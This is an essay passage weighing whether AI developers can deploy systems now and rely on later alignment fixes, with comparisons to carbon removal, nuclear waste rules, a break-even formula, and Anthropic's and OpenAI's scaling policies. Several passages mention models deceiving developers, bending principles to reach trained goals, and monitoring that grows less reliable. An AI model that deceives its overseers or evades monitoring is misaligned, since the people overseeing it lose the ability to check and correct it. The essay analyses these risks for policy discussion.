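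For comparison, the average correlation between individual capability tests was 67.5 per cent. The comparison is slightly unfair to MT-Bench, because a score combining 12 tests is less noisy than any one of them. Ren and colleagues also caution that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, since it may measure nothing useful.

Their finding is a reason to doubt the evidence that alignment and capability progress together, but it concerns models and tests from 2024. People prefer intelligent answers, so a test of preferences rewards intelligence and provides little evidence about whether a capable agent will deceive its developer. Anthropic's August 2026 experiments on ten known failures are harder to dismiss, because agents improved an existing small model's safety scores while its ability to follow precise instructions got worse. Alignment can therefore progress separately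 from capability, at least for faults researchers know how to measure.

### How growth can weaken the fix

Emissions can damage the natural systems that remove carbon. Health Policy Watch quotes a warning that the loss of biodiversity during an overshoot will reduce the world's ability to absorb carbon dioxide. Thawing permafrost releases more carbon dioxide, which adds to the amount that must be removed. In Bednar's scenarios, permafrost accounts for about 5 per cent of the removal needed, but could account for over 30 per cent if the thaw is severe.

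Scaling can similarly weaken alignment techniques. Reading a model's written reasoning has become less reliable as models have improved. Pachocki identifies a related weakness in one of the main alignment methods, which builds good behaviour on what a model has learned from human writing. If developers then train the model hard enough on very difficult goals, it can learn to bend its apparently good principles to fit whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened with another company's model in recent hacking incidents.

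The other common method, rewarding good behaviour during training, works well in typical cases but can fail in situations that the training didn't cover. More capable models are used for more varied work, so they encounter more of those situations.

Climate scientists can estimate how much extra carbon removal a thaw would require, but no comparable estimate exists for how much alignment will weaken as models grow. Monitoring, which OpenAI has relied on most to find out, is among the tools in decline. A developer waiting for a better technique may be losing the means to tell whether it needs one. Researchers may yet halt the decline in monitoring, but a plan to scale now and fix alignment later has to allow for the weakening that scaling causes.

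### How fast research might go

Even a perfect machine for capturing carbon dioxide would require factories, pipelines and a lot of energy. A good alignment technique might spread much faster, because a developer could apply it to a new model and would have nothing to build except more computers. Carbon removal is therefore a poor guide to how long an alignment technique will take to go from a successful experiment to wide use.

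Recent results in mathematics are another reason to doubt confident forecasts of slow research. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted a hypothesis about how long computers need to solve a basic kind of logic problem, which many other results had relied on. In December, Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, in a five-page paper. Anyone who predicted in 2025 that these problems would take many more years was wrong, and a similar prediction about alignment could be wrong too.

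Both results had formal proofs that a computer could check. A mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote a proof, and a false proof does little harm if the checker rejects it. Alignment has no such checker, and a thousand tests can still miss the one dangerous situation.

Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. Rapid progress in mathematics is therefore good evidence about the parts of alignment that researchers can state precisely and check automatically, but weaker evidence about the rest. It is also evidence that AI can speed up capabilities research, which would bring the danger closer.

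Energy forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Solar and wind power have grown faster since the Paris Agreement of 2015 than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted, according to Desdemona Despair, while the newer methods of carbon removal have fallen far short of companies' plans. A developer can't justify confidence in a later alignment technique by pointing only to the technologies that arrived early.

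Some of the necessary work can't go much faster, however capable AI becomes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation takes time in a democracy, as does an agreement between the United States and China to prevent a war over AI. Carbon removal ran into the same kind of limit when local opposition delayed the pipeline to North Dakota.

### What people give up by waiting

Someone who switches from a petrol car to an electric one can still drive to work. Much of the effort to cut emissions replaces fossil fuels with other ways of doing the same thing, so a society can emit less without giving up most of what it used the energy for. Aviation and farming remain difficult, but the existing substitutes work and many have become cheap.

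Wind farms can replace fossil fuels, but a company that doesn't deploy a more capable AI system has no equivalent substitute. If the system could have helped to find a treatment for a disease, some patients will have to wait longer for it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum oppose a race but accept that the benefits of aligned AI could be very large and that having them sooner would be better. The harm from delay is therefore a better argument for proceeding in AI than in climate policy.

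Existing models can reduce the losses from waiting, because people can keep using them while researchers work on the next one. A developer may also be able to offer some of the new system's benefits through a more limited product. Waiting postpones most of the benefit, whereas an irreversible failure could eliminate it. If a medical treatment arrives two years late, that is a serious loss for patients who die in that time, but later patients still receive it.

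Holding back alone may also achieve less in AI than in climate policy. A country that cuts its emissions by a tonne usually reduces the world's total, although some of the activity may move abroad. If an AI developer stops, a rival may build the same system a few months later.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the problem with two countries that can each race or hold back. Each gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Supporters of racing might expect each to get 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reduce this to 1 because of the danger.

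The numbers only rank the outcomes, but in that ranking the extra danger changes little by itself. Racing still ranks above holding back whatever the other country does, by 4 to 3 or by 1 to 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on changing what the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum propose doing this through international agreements and perhaps deterrence. They also suggest that extinction might be much worse than losing to a rival. If so, a country that expected racing to make extinction much more likely would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

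## When a later fix can justify deploying now

A company can be right to deploy a system before the technique that would make it safe is ready. Whether it is right depends on how much could be lost and how much safer the system would be if the company waited.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a company has trained a new system and could wait for researchers to finish an alignment technique before deploying it. Five quantities affect the choice:

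- B is the benefit of using the system for a year.
- T is the number of years the company would have to wait.
- q is the chance that the system is dangerous enough to need the fix.
- L is the loss if it needs the fix and has none that works.
- w is the chance that the fix works if the company waits.

Let p be the chance that the fix works in time if the company deploys now. Deploying now gains T years of benefit and has an expected loss of q(1 − p)L. Waiting gives up those years and has an expected loss of q(1 − w)L. Deploying now is better on average if

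BT − q(1 − p)L > −q(1 − w)L

which simplifies to

p > w − BT / (qL)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. If we measure everything in years of benefit, B equals 1. Suppose the wait is three years, the system has a 10 per cent chance of needing the fix, and the fix has a 99 per cent chance of working after the wait.

If failure would be as bad as losing 100 years of benefit, the break-even probability is 0.99 − 3/100, or 0.96. A company that is 90 per cent sure of the fix should wait, because deploying now gains 3 years of benefit but has an expected loss of 10 years, compared with 1 year for waiting.

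If failure would mean losing 20 years of benefit, the result is 0.99 − 3/2, or −0.51. Every probability is higher than that, so the company should deploy now even if the fix is certain to fail.

| Loss without the fix (years of benefit) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 20 | none: deploy now |
| 50 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 0.987 |

Ordinary software faults belong at the top of the table. Companies release programs with known bugs and repair them later, which is usually reasonable because the bugs do little damage in the meantime. For the bottom rows, a company needs more confidence in the later fix than research forecasts usually deserve. For example, OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team ten months into a four-year plan.

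The answer also depends heavily on q, the chance that the system will need the fix. With a loss of 1,000, lowering q to 1 per cent reduces the break-even probability from 0.96 to 0.69. At 0.3 per cent, deploying now is better whatever the chance of a fix. Two people can agree about alignment research and still disagree about deployment because one thinks the system is less likely to need the fix.

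### Keeping the option to stop

If the fix has only a 50 per cent chance of working even after three years, the break-even probability for a loss of 1,000 falls to 0.47. Pessimism about the fix therefore makes deploying now easier to justify, which seems odd. This happens because the formula assumes that the company will deploy after the wait whatever it has learned. A company that waits can also check whether the finished technique works and, if it doesn't, decide not to deploy the system.

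Kenneth Arrow, who brought moral hazard into health economics, and Anthony Fisher explained the value of this choice in 1974. They considered whether to build on wild land when people will later learn more about what the wilderness is worth. An owner who waits can still build next year, but one who builds can't restore the land. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefit of an irreversible step should be reduced to account for the options it destroys, even if the owner is indifferent to risk. Economists call the value of keeping those options open "option value".

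Suppose the system would provide another 50 years of benefit after the three-year wait, failure would cause a loss of 1,000, and the fix has a 60 per cent chance of working if the company waits.

- Waiting and then deploying regardless is worth 50 − 0.4 × 100, or 10.
- Waiting and deploying only if the fix works is worth 0.6 × 50, or 30.
- Deploying now is worth 53 − 100(1 − p).

Deploying now breaks even with the first policy if the fix has a 57 per cent chance of success, and with the second if it has a 77 per cent chance. Three more years of research would give the fix only a 60 per cent chance, so if the system were deployed now, the chance could reach 77 per cent only if using it greatly improved the research.

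When the fix is almost sure to work (w = 0.99), this option is worth little and raises the break-even probability only from 0.96 to 0.965. The option is worth most when nobody knows whether the fix will work, which is roughly the situation in alignment.

The company must be able to tell whether a safety technique has failed, and be willing to stop if it has. A company that can reliably withdraw a deployed system gets the benefits of deployment while keeping some of the flexibility it would have had by waiting, although withdrawal can't undo harms such as the theft of the model.

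### How relying on a fix changes its chances

A forecast of p, the chance of a working fix, usually assumes that the company will keep working on the fix as hard as before. Deployment can make that assumption false, because once the system is earning money, the company may move people and computing power to the next product. Suppose p starts at 97 per cent, just above the break-even of 96 per cent. If the company then works less on the fix and the chance of failure doubles from 3 to 6 per cent, p falls to 94 per cent and deploying now becomes the wrong choice.

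A company can also put more effort into the fix. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic has indefinitely moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. OpenAI broke its promise of computing power for Superalignment, which is a reason to check on such moves a year later.

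Moral hazard also lowers the odds that a company is willing to accept. Suppose it collects half of the benefit and would bear 5 per cent of the loss. With a total loss of 1,000, its own break-even probability is

0.99 − 1.5 / (0.1 × 50) = 0.69

Society's threshold is still 0.96. If the chance of a fix falls between the company's threshold and society's, deploying now benefits the company but harms society as a whole. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes a similar gap. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but found that selfish actors should be willing to take even larger risks.

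#### Learning from use

Early use can raise the chance of a fix by exposing faults that laboratory tests miss. If early use raises p above w, deploying now is better however large the loss, because waiting would leave the company with a worse technique. Gans (2024) finds that learning about harms mainly from real use generally gives regulators reason to favour faster AI adoption, and more so when people can reverse the adoption.

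But a small trial can teach developers much of what they would learn from a full release, and the lessons have to come in time to be useful. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported a large laboratory trial of whether its models could help people misuse biology. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies end.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which people learn about a technology's risks while industries adopt it. In their model, the best path is to adopt it gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in that productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Most of the benefit of a fast-improving technology lies in the future, so people give up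 relatively little by using it cautiously for the first few years, and doing so helps them avoid the potentially large losses from committing to it before they understand the danger.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a different argument for deferral, as an objection to its own view that people should prepare now for many problems that advanced AI will cause. The objection is that, of these problems, people need to work now only on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. An aligned superintelligence would solve the rest, and preparing for them won't help if it is misaligned. Even on this very optimistic view, people can't defer alignment, because they can't rely on a superintelligence until it is aligned.

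### The cost of a long delay

Bostrom (2026) argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient than like Russian roulette. In *Import AI 445*, Clark (2026) quotes Bostrom's reply to people who want nobody to build it: "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Bostrom counts only effects on people already alive, all of whom will eventually die unless medicine improves enormously.

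The break-even formula roughly shows how much delay this argument can rule out. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If we assume, very generously, that the new system would end all these deaths from the day of its release, and that a failure would kill everyone, the loss from failure is about 133 times the yearly benefit. With the same q and w as before, the break-even probability is 0.76 for a three-year wait and 0.24 for a ten-year wait. For waits longer than about 13 years, deploying now is better even if no fix ever comes.

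This is a good argument against waiting decades, but a much weaker one against waiting a few years. Bostrom similarly concludes that, for many of the settings he tried, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

Bostrom's result in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* depends on leaving out future generations. If their lives count, extinction is a far larger loss, and at L = 10,000 even a 13-year wait has a break-even probability of 0.977. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom wrote that he wouldn't endorse this narrow view all things considered. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still regards the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances.

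### If rivals will deploy anyway

Developers often say that waiting achieves nothing because a rival will deploy a similar system. Suppose there is a chance r that a rival releases an equally useful and equally dangerous system at the start of the wait. Waiting then prevents only a share 1 − r of the extra danger. But it also costs the public only a share 1 − r of the benefit, because people can use the rival's system instead. Deploying now is better if

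(1 − r)BT > (1 − r)qL(w − p)

As long as r is below 1, it cancels out and the break-even probability is still 0.96. The rival makes the company's choice matter less to the public, but it doesn't make deployment more attractive. The company sees this differently because it loses revenue when the public gets the benefit from a rival's system instead.

The argument for deploying now is stronger if the rival is more careless. Suppose the company's fix has a 90 per cent chance of working in time, the rival's fix has a 70 per cent chance, and the rival has an even chance of deploying if the company waits. With no rival, deploying now is worth −7 and waiting is worth −1, so the company should wait. If the rival does deploy, the result is 3 − 30, or −27. Waiting is then worth −14 on average, which is worse than the −7 from deploying now.

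That reversal assumes the company's release keeps the rival's system off the market. If the rival deploys anyway, the careful company has added a second dangerous system. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell powerful models, so an early release doesn't seem to keep competitors away for long. A company could still reduce the danger by using its system to defend other people, but it would have to show that the protection outweighs the added risk.

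The chance that a rival deploys also depends partly on what the company does. Amodei thinks a leading developer can start a "race to the top" on safety. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies soon become more interested in the practice. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing towards both superintelligence and better safety, and encouraging other companies to do the same. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can raise standards without being in the lead, which weakens the case for staying ahead.

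A short delay may hurt a company less than the competition argument suggests. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model, which it may extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Nolan describes this as a delay to training, while Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes it as a delay to public release and wider use by staff. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened, so investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially after a weekend of rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

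### Separate targets for cuts and removal

A government that refuses to count a fix in advance doesn't have to guess whether it will arrive. Climate policy does this with separate targets for emission cuts and carbon removal. Sweden, for example, aims for net zero by 2045 but requires its own emissions to fall by at least 85 per cent from their 1990 level. Removal and other supplementary measures can cover only the rest. The European Union also limits how much carbon uptake by land and forests it can count towards its 2030 target.

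Suppose a country that emits 100 million tonnes a year promises net zero. With a single target, it might plan to cut 50 million tonnes and remove 50 million. If only a third of the removal happens, its net emissions will be about 33 million tonnes. If a separate target had required it to cut 85 million tonnes, leaving 15 million to remove, the same failure would have left it with 10 million.

A separate target for emissions cuts limits the damage only if the country meets it, and governments often miss such targets. Expected removal can also lower the target. A government optimistic about air capture could legislate a 70 per cent cut instead of 85, and the law would then rely on the same gamble.

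A developer could adopt a similar rule by judging each system only on the safeguards it has today. The developer could still publish its hopes for better alignment techniques, but those hopes wouldn't count towards approval.

### Reactors and their waste

California has applied this kind of rule to nuclear power since 1976, when it barred new plants until a state commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The law required a proven method but not a finished repository. In 1978 the commission found that no such technology existed. Power companies challenged the law, but the US Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government can regulate radiation safety, but the court accepted that California was acting for economic reasons, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste could become very expensive.

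The law stopped new projects from adding to the problem, but the state exempted some plants already under way. Diablo Canyon's two reactors began commercial operation in 1985 and 1986 and produced waste for decades. California also couldn't make the federal government build a repository, so supporters of new reactors couldn't meet the condition themselves. Other states passed similar bans and later dropped them. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016, when the United States still had no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants.

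California's rule may also have been too strict. Plants have stored spent fuel in pools and steel casks for decades with little harm to the public, so the loss from late disposal has so far been modest. Under the break-even formula, going ahead requires much less confidence in the fix when the loss is modest. Such a ban makes more sense when a late fix would be catastrophic.

#### Confidence in place of a demonstration

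The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, required less. In 1977 it said it would continue to license reactors only if it had reasonable confidence that someone could and would dispose of the waste safely in due course. It set out this "waste confidence" in a formal decision in 1984, when it expected a repository by 2007 to 2009. In 1990 it moved the date to the first quarter of the twenty-first century. In 2010 it dropped the date and said a repository would be available "when necessary".

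The expected wait grew from about 25 years to as many as 35, and then had no stated end. The Commission kept licensing plants throughout because it could always renew its confidence.

In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the 2010 version because the Commission had not examined the environmental effects of never having a repository, and had not properly assessed leaks and fires in spent-fuel pools. The Commission stopped issuing final reactor licences for about two years while it studied what would happen if plants had to store the waste indefinitely. It then adopted a new rule and resumed licensing, and the court upheld the rule in 2016. The lawsuit made the Commission examine the case in which the fix never comes, but it didn't produce a repository.

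Even setting money aside for the fix did not ensure that it arrived on time. Under a 1982 law, power companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity into a federal fund for waste disposal, and the government promised to start collecting their waste in 1998. It missed the deadline and has since paid the companies more than $10 billion in damages, at taxpayers' expense.

### If-then commitments

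AI companies have tried to avoid both a permanent ban and open-ended confidence by making if-then commitments, which are promises to have stated safeguards in place before training further or deploying a system with a stated capability. For example, if tests show that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, the company must have strong protection against misuse and theft before it continues. The company can keep scaling until it reaches the dangerous capability, but then it needs a working safeguard rather than a forecast of one.

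This works only if researchers can tell when a model has crossed the threshold, someone has already defined the safeguards, and the company stops if it can't provide them. Anthropic had trouble with all three conditions.

#### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. The policy therefore relied on a later fix for the most dangerous future models. Anthropic expected to define those safeguards later, and hoped that by then governments would help with measures no company could manage alone.

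Anthropic also promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this promise was weaker than many people believed. A footnote in the first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

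The lower levels did change what the company built. To meet level 3, Anthropic developed better filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. But in May 2025 Anthropic also narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). The company calls this a minor revision, though it shows how a developer can make a condition easier to meet just as it starts to apply.

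The next threshold was harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of a junior researcher. If it could, the company would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic admitted that ruling this out was becoming more difficult, and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it rewrote the policy, removing both that threshold and the promise to pause. The new threshold is reached when AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

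Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- Some of the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company. The research organisation RAND considers its top level of security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".
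- If Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have meant expensive safeguards or even a pause.

In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes an overall risk assessment every three to six months and a list of safety goals it calls nonbinding. It is keeping its level 3 protections regardless of what rivals do, but has moved the stronger security standards into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic used to start from strict future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but it now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

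Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Pausing would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, whereas reporting that the risk is too high and proceeding anyway would not. They also object that the company sets its own goals and mostly grades its own work. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

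On balance they think the change is defensible, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. Their view is reasonable, but they concede most of the case against relying on later safeguards. In 2023 Anthropic expected that it could define strong enough protections by the time it needed them. When that time came, it found that it couldn't achieve some of them, and it changed the condition instead of pausing.

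The company has since delayed a model without a formal promise to do so. It clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, and the delay came in November. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic also held back the general release of new models because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough. But without a formal promise, the company can also choose not to pause, and the public then can't point to a rule it has broken.

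#### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking, and also during development for a model with "Critical" capability. OpenAI had not yet specified the Critical safeguards, but it wrote that it would halt further development until it had. That rule makes an undefined safeguard less dangerous, because the company has to stop while it works out what it needs. OpenAI partly followed the rule in August 2026, when it paused some training for two weeks, though it was defining the stronger requirements and trying to meet them at the same time.

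The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Fortune (2025) reported that this provision drew criticism.

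These conditions would prevent OpenAI from copying the most careless company, but a series of small reductions in safeguards could still do serious damage. Suppose a reckless developer creates a 10 per cent risk, and five others respond by relaxing their safeguards. If each adds half a percentage point, each can say that it barely changed the total, but together they add 2.5 points. Under the clause, existing danger also counts as a reason to accept more. But even if one disaster is already fairly likely, avoiding a second source of disaster may be just as valuable as before.

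#### Making the conditions mandatory

Pachocki wants to turn company policies such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development". Independent auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. Lehane asks Congress for mandatory capability-based rules and for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. If every leading developer has to meet the same condition, a company that waits will no longer lose customers to one that doesn't.

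Amodei has suggested slowing development either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or by forbidding them to train and deploy new models until they have matching safeguards. Johnson reports that he prefers the second, because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He would let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted.

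Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and notes that Amodei was calling for a slower race while his company was winning it. This conflict of interest is a good reason to want independent enforcement, but it doesn't count against the rule, because slowing everyone down may benefit the public as well as the leading company.

A law would not by itself solve the measurement problem that Anthropic described, because regulators would also struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. They would need enough access to check the company's answer. Amodei wants outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors have. Johnson reports that Anthropic has already brought in evaluators from METR and two other organisations.

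Legislators would also have to decide what happens while a safeguard is missing or its effectiveness is disputed. California refused to approve new plants, while the federal regulator licensed them for decades because it was confident a solution would come. If a system's failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, California's default is the better choice under the break-even calculation, as long as the developer can meet the condition for approval through its own research and an independent body can recognise when it has.
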